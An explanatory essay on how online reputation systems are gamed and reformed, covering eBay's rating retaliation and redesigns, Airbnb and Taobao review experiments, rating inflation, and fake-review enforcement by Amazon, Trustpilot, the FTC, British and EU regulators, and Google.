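Until 2007, the buyer and seller in an eBay transaction could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) found that 67% of about 743,000 rated users had a score of 100% positive. They also cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, which suggests that the scores overstated buyers' satisfaction.

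Fear of retaliation explains part of the gap. Bolton and colleagues, who advised eBay on changing the system, examined 700,000 transactions from seven countries. About 70% of traders left a rating. If each side had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did so in 64%. Their ratings also tended to match, with a correlation of 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did (1 means perfect agreement).

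When both sides left a bad rating, the buyer had rated first in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

Sellers probably retaliated partly out of anger, but retaliation also benefited them. Future buyers could see the retaliatory rating in the seller's history and take it as a warning. The rating also gave the seller something to bargain with, because eBay would remove a pair of ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them. Buyers had reason to worry about a bad rating, since about 65% of eBay's traders both bought and sold, and a single score covered both roles.

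Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings. The threat of it could still have mattered, because a buyer who kept quiet gave the seller nothing to retaliate against. eBay's proxy metric therefore treated intimidated buyers much like satisfied ones, leaving both out or recording both as positive.

However, preventing sellers and buyers from responding to each other's ratings could make complaints look more common than they were. Sellers often left a positive rating and asked for one in return, which put many good transactions on record. Without that exchange, satisfied buyers might not bother to rate.

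### Two designs in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues compared two solutions. The first was blind ratings, in which neither side would see the other's rating until both had submitted one or the deadline had passed. The second kept the open ratings and added detailed seller ratings, which only buyers could give and sellers could not trace to an individual buyer.

RentACoder, where customers hired programmers, switched to blind ratings in May 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings did not change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, hid ratings for 21 days. There, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site. Brazil's postal service or Brazilians' rating habits could explain much of that difference.

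To compare the designs under the same conditions, the researchers had 192 students trade for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a good. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose a quality q between 0 and 1. The seller earned p − 100q and the buyer gained qv − p, where p was the price and v was the good's value to the buyer at q = 1.

Suppose a good worth 200 to the buyer sells for 150. If the seller delivers full quality, each side gains 50. If the seller delivers half quality, the seller gains 100 and the buyer loses 50. The seller's main reason to deliver anything is that later buyers can see the seller's score.

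| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus detailed seller ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Quality, compared with open ratings | – | 9 points higher (not significant) | 20 points higher |
| Total gains from trade, compared with open ratings | – | 16% higher (not significant) | 27% higher |

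Buyers praised perfect goods and criticized terrible ones under every design. When sellers could no longer retaliate, buyers became stricter mainly about goods of 40% to 99% quality, which they had often let pass before.

With only 64 students per design, the experiment cannot show whether blind ratings work less well than detailed ones or just produced a noisier result. It also left out dishonest buyers. Buyers paid automatically, so none could deserve a bad rating, which made retaliation easy to identify. But this also meant that silencing sellers did no harm. On a real site, silencing them might stop honest sellers from warning one another about a buyer who makes false claims.

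eBay chose detailed seller ratings and introduced them worldwide by May 2007. Buyers could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay showed only the averages, and only after a seller had received at least ten ratings.

Buyers used eBay's new detailed ratings to make complaints they would not make openly. Among buyers whose detailed ratings averaged one star, about 15% still gave the seller a positive open rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 46.8% of those who also gave a negative open rating. The open ratings hardly changed, so a newcomer to eBay who looked only at the percentage of positive open ratings would have missed most of the new information.

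### After eBay stopped sellers from retaliating

In May 2008 eBay began allowing sellers to leave only positive ratings for buyers, or none. eBay said sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers did. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used this change to study whether more honest ratings make sellers behave better. They followed about 15,000 American users who had offered laptops, music players, model trains, trading cards or food and wine. Detailed seller ratings had already been anonymous for a year, so the researchers treated them as a consistent measure of service before and after the change.

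Those ratings were averages over the previous 12 months, so they hid sudden changes. If a seller's new ratings jump from 4.70 stars to 4.76 and arrive at a steady pace, the public average is only 4.73 after six months. Klein and colleagues worked out the size of the jump from the share of each seller's ratings that buyers had given since May 2008.

| Sellers | Average new rating before | Average new rating after |
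|---|---|---|
| All | 4.71 | 4.76 |
| Below the median before the change | 4.59 | 4.68 |
| At or above the median before the change | 4.81 | 4.85 |

Because nearly all sellers had high ratings, an increase of 0.06 stars would have moved a seller from roughly the 40th percentile to the 60th. Weaker sellers improved about three times as much as stronger ones. Some of that could be regression to the mean, but when Klein and colleagues grouped sellers by their ratings from nine months earlier, the weaker ones also improved only after May 2008.

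Sellers could probably improve without much difficulty. In 470 negative comments from before the change, 43% of buyers complained about communication and 38% said that the item had not arrived. Answering emails and posting parcels takes some effort, but far less than making a better product. The result may therefore not apply to sellers of faulty products, such as a blender that breaks after three months.

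Klein and colleagues found no sign that the change drove bad sellers away. Before the change, about 1.2% of sellers became inactive each month, and this rate did not rise significantly afterwards, even among sellers with poor ratings. The sellers who stayed did not become less active either.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, also found that the quality of eBay's marketplace improved after the same change, but they attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share. A shift in market share can improve buyers' experience even if no seller behaves differently. If one seller disappoints 2% of its customers and another disappoints 10%, and they have equal sales, 6% of buyers are disappointed. If the worse seller's share falls to 20%, the figure drops to 3.6%.

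The two studies may differ partly because they cover different sellers. Klein and colleagues followed people who were already selling in May 2007, and could measure service only for those who received at least ten detailed ratings in a year. They would have missed a fall in the number of bad newcomers, and small sellers who gave up. The studies differ more on how the change worked than on whether it did. A similar question is whether the top of the phone book attracts bad plumbers or makes plumbers worse. eBay's experience suggests that both who sells and how they behave can matter.

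Neither study had a comparison group of sellers unaffected by the rule, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. But a slow trend is an unlikely explanation, because the detailed ratings were flat before May 2008 and began to rise immediately afterwards.

Ending retaliation also gave buyers more power. Even before the change, some sellers said that buyers had threatened bad ratings to extract concessions. eBay later made several changes in response to sellers' concerns about this, and stopped allowing ratings to be withdrawn by mutual agreement so that people could no longer bargain over them.

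### Counting the buyers who stay silent

Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, two economists who worked with eBay, developed a measure called "effective percent positive" to use the information in missing ratings. It divides a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, including unrated ones, whereas the ordinary percentage divides them only by the number of positive and negative ratings.

The following two invented sellers look identical on the ordinary measure.

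| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive ratings | 693 | 396 |
| Negative ratings | 7 | 4 |
| Silent buyers | 300 | 600 |
| Percent positive | 99% | 99% |
| Effective percent positive | 69.3% | 39.6% |

If disappointed buyers tend to stay silent, the seller whose buyers leave ratings less often is probably worse. But buyers can also stay silent for other reasons. A stamp collector who uses eBay every week may rate every purchase, while someone buying a phone charger may never think to rate it. The comparison is therefore more reliable between sellers of similar goods.

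In a large experiment, eBay moved sellers with a higher effective percent positive up in the search results of randomly chosen buyers. These buyers were more likely to return to eBay. Nosko and Tadelis argue that a marketplace has a stronger interest in buyers returning than any one seller does, because a buyer who has a bad experience with one seller may blame the whole site, and that seller bears only part of the loss.

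Effective percent positive is harder to raise with sham orders than the ordinary percentage. Seller B would need about 970 sham orders with positive ratings to match seller A, nearly as many as B's real sales. But B could also match A by persuading 300 of its 600 silent buyers to leave positive ratings, and polite reminders might achieve that without any improvement in the goods. Reminders could also make silence less informative, much as prompted reviews seem to have delayed falls in games' labels on Steam.

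The eBay experiment could not test whether sellers would game the new ranking, because they had little reason to do so. When only a small share of buyers see a ranking, gaming it improves a seller's position with only those buyers. Randomising buyers therefore shows clearly whether a new metric picks better sellers today, but it is a poor test of whether the metric will still do so once all buyers see the ranking.

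### Airbnb's test of blind reviews

Airbnb tested blind reviews in a randomised experiment, which eBay had not done. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) describes the experiment. Airbnb hid one group's reviews until both the guest and the host had written one, and published the other group's reviews immediately.

Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and the exchange of favours, and ratings fell as a result. It also led people to write more reviews, whereas in the laboratory blind ratings made both sides less likely to rate. Fradkin and colleagues think Airbnb's users wanted to see what the other person had written, or wanted their own review to appear. The students in the laboratory were rating anonymous strangers on the quality of an imaginary good, so they had less to be curious about than someone who had just hosted a stranger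 at home.

But the more candid reviews did not reduce the problem of poor hosts and guests on the site. Perhaps the change in ratings was too small to affect many bookings, or people had already learned to spot the criticism implied in a polite review.

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) studied a second Airbnb experiment, which addressed the cold-start problem by offering guests coupons to review listings that had no reviews. The coupons produced more reviews, which were more negative on average than those written without payment. This suggests that unpaid reviews had been too positive.

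But the additional reviews did not change how many nights the hosts sold or improve measures of the quality of their guests' stays, though they did affect which kinds of bookings took place. A host who would soon have received a review anyway gains little from getting one a few weeks earlier, so the coupons might have mattered more in a market where newcomers wait longer for their first customers.

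### Paying for honest reviews on Taobao

Taobao let sellers publicly promise a rebate to every customer who wrote a detailed review, whether it was favourable or not. Sellers paid for the rebates themselves and could not choose which customers to reward. The average payment was about 20 cents, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016), in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, found that better sellers were more likely to offer these rebates. The theory behind this is signalling, in which an offer reveals a seller's quality because a worse seller would not profit from making it.

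For example, suppose each favourable review brings a seller $0.50 in later profit and each unfavourable one costs $0.50. Out of 100 honest reviews, a good seller gets 90 favourable ones and a poor seller gets 40. Each seller pays $20 in rebates.

| Offer | Good seller | Poor seller |
|---|---|---|
| Rebate for any review | Gains $20 | Loses $30 |
| The same payment, but only for praise | Gains $30 | Gains $30 |

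A rebate for any review, good or bad, therefore distinguishes the two sellers, whereas both would pay for praise, as Amazon sellers did on Facebook. The Facebook offers were also secret, so shoppers could not take them into account.

Items with rebates sold nearly 30% more on Taobao. It is hard to attribute the whole difference to the rebate, because Li and colleagues also found that better sellers offered rebates, and those sellers might have sold more anyway. But better sellers did opt in, as the theory predicts, which is roughly the reverse of what He and colleagues found among sellers who bought fake reviews.

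Open rebates give good newcomers an honest way to start, but customers who want the 20 cents may write long reviews with little in them. A seller could also promise the rebate publicly and still bribe a few reviewers separately for praise.

### Ratings that rise without fraud

Ratings can also become less useful over the years without retaliation or bribery. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, studied an online marketplace for freelance work where scores had risen sharply, until many workers were at or near the maximum. Some of the increase came from more satisfied customers, but at least 35% to 45% of it came from customers applying lower standards.

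Customers' kindness is enough to inflate ratings. When the average is 4.0, a customer can give a decent worker four stars without doing any harm. When it is 4.8, the same four stars may keep the worker from getting the next job, so a customer who would feel guilty about that gives five. This raises the average and puts more pressure on the next customer. The published version of *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) concludes that the power to harm makes ratings effective but also makes them less informative over time.

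The marketplace then introduced a separate, private rating, and customers were candid at first. When the marketplace suddenly began making this feedback public, these scores started to inflate too. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the rating system was new and only its consequences for workers had changed.

Klein and colleagues took a rise in eBay's anonymous star ratings as a sign of better service, but rating inflation could also have contributed. Anonymity protects buyers from retaliation, but a low rating can still hurt the seller, so a buyer who felt sorry for a struggling seller could have been too generous. Inflation usually builds up gradually, though, and eBay's ratings rose soon after a specific change, with the largest increases among the worst sellers. Better service therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of that rise, but inflation could explain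 a similar rise spread over ten years.

### Ranking eBay's offers by price

Better ratings do little for shoppers who never see the best offers. eBay's search results used to mix many listings for the same product with listings for similar ones. After a redesign, shoppers could first choose an exact product, such as a particular video game, and then compare sellers' offers, which eBay ranked mainly by price. In *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce*, Dinerstein, Einav and colleagues (2018) combined data on what people viewed and bought with a model of how sellers set prices, and estimated that sellers of identical goods had margins of about 10%.

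The redesign strengthened competition by increasing sellers' potential gain from cutting prices. For example, if a game costs a seller $30 and ten copies a week sell at $36, the weekly profit is $60. If cutting the price to $33 brings only four more sales, profit falls to $42. If the cut moves the seller to the top of a list and raises sales to 25, profit rises to $75. Prices fell after the redesign, and the model accounts for most of the redesign's effects.

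Sellers in this case responded to the ranking as buyers would want. Pricewatch had also ranked by price, but its retailers responded with poor memory modules and hidden shipping charges. The outcome depends on how much the price leaves out. Two sealed copies of a game are nearly the same, so the cheaper one is usually the better deal, but two memory modules of the same size may differ in quality.

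A later experiment on eBay illustrated how much harder the problem is when products differ. According to Dinerstein and colleagues, a search page has to guide shoppers to the product they want most and also give sellers a reason to lower prices. Showing fewer offers, sorted by price, encourages sellers to cut prices but can hide a slightly more expensive item that a shopper would have preferred.

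Sellers with eBay's quality badge also set their prices differently from other sellers and responded differently to changes in the ranking. A marketplace that ignores its badges when it redesigns its search results may therefore misjudge how sellers will respond.

### Making a badge harder to earn

eBay also made the badge itself more demanding, and the effect varied between types of goods because some categories had more sellers who fell short of the new standard. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, used this variation. They found that more new sellers entered the categories where the badge had become harder to get, until the market settled down. The entrants included more very good and more very bad sellers than before, and overall quality rose slightly. Some established sellers also improved their service to keep the badge.

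A stricter standard for a badge can attract bad sellers, as a hypothetical market with nine sellers, whose quality runs from 1 to 9, shows. Buyers see only whether a seller has the badge, and they expect each seller to have the average quality of its group.

| Minimum quality for the badge | Average quality with the badge | Average quality without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 3.5 |

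Raising the minimum for a badge improves the reputation of both the badged and unbadged groups. A seller of quality 9 now belongs to a more exclusive group, and a seller of quality 1 benefits from being grouped with the decent sellers who just lost their badges. Sellers of quality 5 and 6 do much worse, because buyers now expect 3.5 from them instead of 7. They have a strong reason to improve or to find an easier way to reach the standard.

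*Raising the Bar*, the published version (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023), includes a model in which the badge threshold affects prices as well as quality. Setting the threshold therefore changes which sellers are in the market, in addition to providing information about existing ones.

In data from eBay's British site, Daniel Elfenbein and co-authors found that a badge helped sellers more if they had short records or sold in categories where few others had one. This fits the cold-start problem, since a buyer who can already see 5,000 ratings doesn't need a badge to form an opinion. It is also a reason to be cautious about tougher standards, because new sellers have the most to gain from a badge but may have the most trouble qualifying if it requires a long history.

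### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for secrecy is much stronger when platforms hide who gave a rating than when they hide how they use it. When eBay hid individual detailed ratings, buyers could complain with almost no risk of retaliation. Airbnb also reduced retaliation by hiding reviews temporarily. Hardt and colleagues argued that outsiders can learn a secret rule from its decisions, but eBay's experiment with silent buyers was too short and covered too little of the market to show how soon sellers would do so. The freelance marketplace kept ratings honest by hiding them from everyone, but this meant customers couldn't use them, and the ratings became less candid once customers could.

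Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that combining several metrics works best when a trick can raise only one of them. eBay's detailed ratings moved in that direction by covering four aspects of a sale separately. But the four averages followed very similar paths around the 2008 change, which suggests that many buyers were rating the sale as a whole each time. Four ratings from the same person may add less protection than two measures from different sources, such as ratings and returns. In the laboratory, however, Bolton and colleagues found that taking detailed ratings into account changed the estimated chance of getting high quality by about 6 percentage points on average and helped buyers distinguish between sellers with the same ordinary score.

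Some of the most promising evidence supports signals that are expensive for bad sellers to imitate. Taobao's rebates attracted better sellers because honest reviews were worth less to bad sellers, and this would hold even if everyone knew how the system worked. Effective percent positive seems more vulnerable because, although it makes sham orders expensive, sellers can still cheaply send buyers reminders to leave feedback.

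Waiting for later outcomes, such as whether a buyer returns to the site, catches faults that a rating on the second day would miss, but a dishonest seller can exploit the delay. If a seller who gets 100 ratings a month averages 4.8 stars for a year and then starts sending out junk that earns two stars, their 12-month average is still 4.57 a month later. Blind ratings have a similar weakness, because a seller who expects a complaint can withhold their own rating and keep the buyer's hidden until the deadline. On MercadoLivre, that could leave other shoppers without a warning for three weeks.

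eBay reduced this problem by using a slow measure and a fast one together. The detailed ratings showed how a seller had behaved over the past year, while the open ratings appeared at once, with comments, and warned shoppers about the latest sales. This combination became more useful after May 2008, when buyers no longer had to fear retaliation for an honest open rating.

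## Bans, removals and consumer law

eBay's reforms mostly changed how much sellers could gain from a good record. Platforms and governments also punish gaming directly, by deleting fake reviews, suing the people who sell them and fining the businesses that buy them.

### Amazon's ban and its lawsuits

In October 2016 Amazon banned reviews written in exchange for free or discounted products, with exceptions for advance copies of books and for Vine, its own review programme. Amazon picks Vine's reviewers, so a new product can get its first reviews without the seller choosing friendly reviewers.

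The ban did not end the practice. Three years later, He and colleagues found Amazon sellers openly recruiting reviewers in Facebook groups. The ban also gave reviewers a new reason not to disclose free products, because disclosure would be evidence of a violation.

Amazon also sues review brokers, businesses that sell or solicit fake reviews. Amazon says it took legal action against 115 brokers in two years, and that this led more than 40 brokers and related websites to stop operating in 2024. That year a court in Milan shut down one site, Realreviews.it, and permanently banned its operator from similar work. In 2025 Amazon and Tripadvisor sued the operators of another Italian site, accusing them of refunding purchases and offering other payments in return for five-star reviews.

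One broker can serve many sellers, so shutting it down may prevent more fake reviews than banning a single seller. But a broker can easily replace a website, much as new Facebook groups appeared whenever Facebook deleted old ones. The order against the Milan operator is harder to evade, at least for someone who lives in the court's jurisdiction.

### What removal counts can show

The table's yearly figures for Amazon come from the company's *Creating a trustworthy reviews experience* and its later statements. The figures for Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses, come from its 2026 report, as described in NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026).

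| Year | Suspected fakes that Amazon blocked | Fakes that Trustpilot removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 200 million | – |
| 2022 | Over 200 million | – |
| 2024 | More than 275 million | 4.5 million |
| 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" | 7.8 million |

Amazon gave a vaguer figure for 2025 than for 2024, so the number could have gone up or down. It also reported that its legal actions closed more than 100 websites in 2025, but that count includes sites involved in other scams, so it isn't comparable with the 40 from the year before.

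Trustpilot's figures are more useful because they include a total. People submitted 70 million reviews in 2025, and Trustpilot judged 11% of them fake. The number it removed rose by 73% in a year, and it warned that people were using AI to cheat more. But, as with Apple's counts of blocked ratings, better detection could explain the rise even if cheating did not increase.

Trustpilot's automated systems caught more than 90% of the fake reviews. That percentage presumably covers only the fakes the company found, since it cannot count the ones it missed.

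Tests by outsiders can reveal some fake reviews that platforms miss. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes a French review, posted by two reviewers within two days of each other, that translated as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!" One of the fake reviewers had also praised a business that already carried a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour. That business still had a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had reviewed nothing else.

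Many honest people write only one review, so the 91% would be easier to interpret next to the figure for ordinary businesses. Trustpilot removed suspected fakes from the businesses involved after Which? investigated. The test shows that even blatant fakes can get through, but it doesn't measure how often.

### How uneven enforcement can spread cheating

Sellers also judge enforcement by what they see their competitors get away with. Gawer and Harracá summarise their 2025 study in *The Hidden Cost of Inconsistent Platform Governance*. They interviewed 46 Amazon sellers, service providers and employees, observed nine events for sellers, followed online forums and read 680 documents from 2012 to 2024.

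Sellers complained that Amazon's rules were unclear and changed without warning, and that Amazon's departments passed their cases around without resolving them. Their main grievance was that Amazon might suspend them for a minor mistake while competitors who posted fake reviews, sold counterfeits or hijacked other sellers' listings seemed to go unpunished.

Gawer and Harracá argue that this leads to misconduct in stages. Sellers see cheats prosper and stop trusting Amazon to enforce its rules. Some then start to think of cheating as self-defence. One compared selling on Amazon to playing a board game in which "everyone's cheating", where any player would probably start cheating too.

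This excuse makes some economic sense, because in Dellarocas's model a firm that alone stays honest loses out. But people who have broken rules have a motive to blame whoever enforces them. The interviewees ranged from fully compliant sellers to repeat offenders, and a sample of 46 chosen for detailed interviews cannot show how common each kind is.

The study is also better evidence of how sellers perceive enforcement than of how Amazon enforces its rules. A seller can see a rival's suspicious reviews but may not know that Amazon has warned the rival or lowered its listing in search. If manipulation spreads because sellers think their rivals go unpunished, Amazon could reduce the spread by making penalties more visible.

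Automatic bans based on shared reviewers could backfire. They might catch more cheats, but they would also punish more innocent sellers, who would then have good reason to distrust Amazon.

### Whether platforms gain from fake reviews

Uneven enforcement might be a simple failure, or a platform might profit from it. Marketing professors Fei Long and Yunchuan Liu developed a model in which advertising can make some fakes profitable for a marketplace. The platform in the model earns money from ads as well as from commission on sales because Amazon took in $38 billion from advertising in 2022, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Buyer and seller beware*.

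The argument has four steps:

1. Some shoppers, called explorers, compare several products and favour those with high ratings, strong past sales or a badge. Others look only at the top ordinary result and the top advertisement.
2. Sellers bid for the advertising slot. A seller can afford to bid more if the people who see its product are more likely to buy it.
3. Fake reviews and fake sales make a product look more attractive, which raises what its seller will bid.
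4. The platform therefore chooses which fakes to tolerate partly by their effect on its advertising income.

Suppose a platform auctions a slot each day, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The seller of a good kettle would pay up to $100 and the seller of a poor one up to $20, so the platform collects $20. If buying fake reviews lets the poor kettle's seller bid $60, the good kettle still wins, but its seller pays $60. The platform therefore earns $40 more a day by leaving the fake reviews up.

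The incentive reverses when the two products are close in appeal. Their sellers might then compete on price, which reduces the platform's commission. At a 10% rate, for example, cutting a kettle's price from $40 to $30 lowers the commission on each sale from $4 to $3. The platform in the model would rather increase the stronger product's lead, so it has no reason to tolerate the weaker one's fakes. Between these extremes, it has little reason to favour either product.

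According to Gies College of Business' *The dark side of online shopping* (2023), Liu doubts that banning sellers' fakes would be enough, because a platform could make a weak product look better in other ways, such as giving it an undeserved badge. The article presents such manipulation as something platforms actually do, but a mathematical model cannot establish that.

The main reply is that platforms lose more from distrust than they gain from fakes. Suppose the fakes lead four shoppers a day to buy the poor kettle, and all four then shop elsewhere. The platform loses money overall if it would have earned more than $10 from each shopper's future purchases. Nosko and Tadelis's experiment on eBay supports part of this reply, because buyers were more likely to return when eBay showed them better sellers. Gandhi and colleagues' later estimates also suggest that fake reviews ultimately harm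 Amazon, though their earlier draft suggested the opposite.

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) adds legal liability to the costs that fakes impose on a platform. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices and, according to its documents, is examining whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. As of October 2026, the bureau had made no finding. If it obtains internal records of how Amazon weighed removals against revenue, those records would be more direct evidence than any of these models.

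### The American rule and the first cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a rule on fake reviews on 14 August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices:

- Writing, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what experience they had, including reviews written by AI.
- Paying for reviews on the condition that they express a particular opinion.
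- Posting reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection.
- Presenting a review site that the company controls as independent.
- Suppressing bad reviews through groundless threats, or withholding them while claiming to show them all.
- Buying or selling fake signs of popularity on social media, such as followers and views.

The ban on paying for a particular opinion covers the Facebook refunds that sellers gave only for five-star reviews. Taobao's rebates, which sellers paid for any detailed review, would not break that part of the rule. The distinction fits the evidence that open rebates attracted better sellers.

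The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each knowing violation. If a fake review earns a seller $20 after costs, buying it pays only when the chance of the full penalty is below about 1 in 2,650. But many sellers are beyond the FTC's easy reach, which weakens the deterrent. They include the Chinese sellers behind most of the products that He and colleagues could trace. The rule also exempts websites that merely host other people's reviews, so it puts little pressure on marketplaces to catch these sellers.

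Enforcement started slowly. The first significant public step came in December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to *Seeing Stars* (National Law Review, 2026). That month it also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of generating false reviews. *FTC Updates* (Forster and Pung, 2026) attributes the reversal to President Trump's executive order on AI. The rule still bans fake reviews written with such tools.

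In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as helping children grow taller. The agency alleged that the company offered customers incentives for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones and used invented social media profiles to praise the product.

A month later the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair firms that did not exist. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, its listings gave addresses near the customer's home, but the company employed no technicians. The complaint alleges that the owner, employees and relatives posted five-star reviews with photos of real people, and that the company bought more reviews. After customers paid a fee, the company tried to find someone to do the job, often without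 success.

In both cases the alleged reviews supported a wider deception about what the company was selling. The same was true of Digital Forensics Corporation, whose operations a federal court halted in October. Newsroom America reported that the FTC had accused the company of using deceptive reviews and false promises to defraud victims of sextortion, a form of blackmail over sexual images. These cases may deter outright frauds, but they are weaker evidence that the law has changed how ordinary sellers behave, such as those who buy 20 reviews for a mediocre product.

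The largest recent settlement involved real reviews. On 24 November 2026 the FTC sued the fashion retailer Shein, which agreed to pay $100 million. According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), the FTC alleged that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews that contained certain helpful words, but sent lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. The FTC also alleged that Shein suppressed reviews from customers who had returned items.

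Such a filter can inflate a rating without any fake reviews. If a dress gets 60 five-star reviews and 40 one-star reviews, its average is 3.4. Blocking half of the one-star reviews raises it to 4.0. Suppressing reviews from people who returned the dress would probably raise it further, since those buyers are especially likely to be disappointed.

Shein's $100 million settlement covers late deliveries, poor customer service and false claims about cotton and suppliers as well as the filtering, so the amount doesn't show how seriously the FTC took the filtering. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that Shein did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account. The settlement still needed court approval at the start of December.

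### Duties on platforms in Britain and the European Union

British law puts more responsibility on the sites that publish reviews. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires these sites to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer and competition regulator, previously had to go to court to enforce consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide itself that a company broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

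Google and Amazon made formal promises to the CMA in January and June 2025, ending investigations the regulator had opened in 2021 under older law. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had boosted their ratings with fake reviews, and to stop repeat offenders from receiving reviews. Amazon agreed to improve its detection of fake reviews and to penalise offenders, including by banning them. It also promised to tackle "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches a good product's reviews to a different product.

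Google's warnings may work better than the general banner in Akesson and colleagues' mock shop, because they show customers which business to avoid. But a dishonest business could get a rival flagged by buying obviously fake reviews for it, the same risk that He and colleagues saw in bans.

The EU's rules, which took effect in May 2022, focus on disclosure. A business that shows customer reviews must explain whether and how it makes sure that the reviews come from people who bought or used the product. A site that doesn't check can comply by saying so, but if it claims that its reviewers are real customers, it must take reasonable steps to verify this. EU law also bans posting or commissioning fake reviews. When national authorities act together against an infringement that affects several countries, the maximum fine they can impose must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

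Refunded purchases pass such checks, so a shop could truthfully claim to verify its reviewers while publishing reviews that sellers paid for.

In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined the review site Trustpilot about $4.6 million for misleading customers about how its service worked and for failing to verify that reviews were authentic.

### Explaining a ranking without helping people game it

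A 2019 EU regulation, which took effect in July 2020, also required platforms to tell sellers the main factors in their rankings and why some mattered more than others. Since May 2022, the EU has required marketplaces to give shoppers similar information. These requirements help explain why Amazon and Google publicly describe the general factors in their rankings.

An honest seller that learns late deliveries lower its position can hire another packer. But if a marketplace disclosed that 50 reviews in a month triggered a boost, sellers would know exactly how many to buy. The 2019 regulation therefore allowed platforms to withhold details that would, with reasonable certainty, enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results.

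A platform can reduce the conflict by explaining what it rewards but keeping secret how it detects fakes. Sellers can improve their delivery times without knowing how many shared reviewers will trigger an investigation. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model implies that disclosure does little harm when real improvement is the easiest way to raise the score. When buying reviews is easier, secrecy may delay gaming, but it also keeps honest sellers from knowing what the platform rewards.

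A platform can use the exception for manipulation to hide a ranking that favours its own products, because the platform usually decides initially which details would help cheats.

### Google's site reputation policy in Europe

A dispute over Google Search shows how a rule against gaming can conflict with competition law. In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "parasite SEO", in which a company publishes pages on an established website to benefit from that site's high search ranking. ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a trusted medical site hosting a poor page that promotes online casinos. The casinos' promoters benefit from the site's reputation, which serves as a proxy for the quality of its pages.

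Google's reviewers could demote such pages by hand. Publishers objected that this also affected sponsored sections and product reviews produced with commercial partners, which are ordinary sources of income for newspapers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that limits the power of the largest platforms. The Commission was examining whether Google gave publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search results, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). A violation could have cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

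Google offered changes to its site reputation policy in May 2026 and announced new terms on 28 August. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual demotions under the policy do not affect searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) from 30 August. Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own. Some publishers can also take disputes to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

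Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, explains how separating a page from its host site's reputation differs from demoting it. Suppose a newspaper's coupon page would score 30 by itself but scores 80 with the newspaper's reputation. Separation returns it to 30, while a demotion could push it below 30. After separation, a useful coupon page can therefore still compete on its merits, and a worthless casino page loses its advantage.

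The Commission welcomed the change and said the old policy had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission planned to monitor how Google applied the change. ITIF, a think tank critical of the DMA, argues that European users may now see more spam and that Google made its product worse under threat of a fine.

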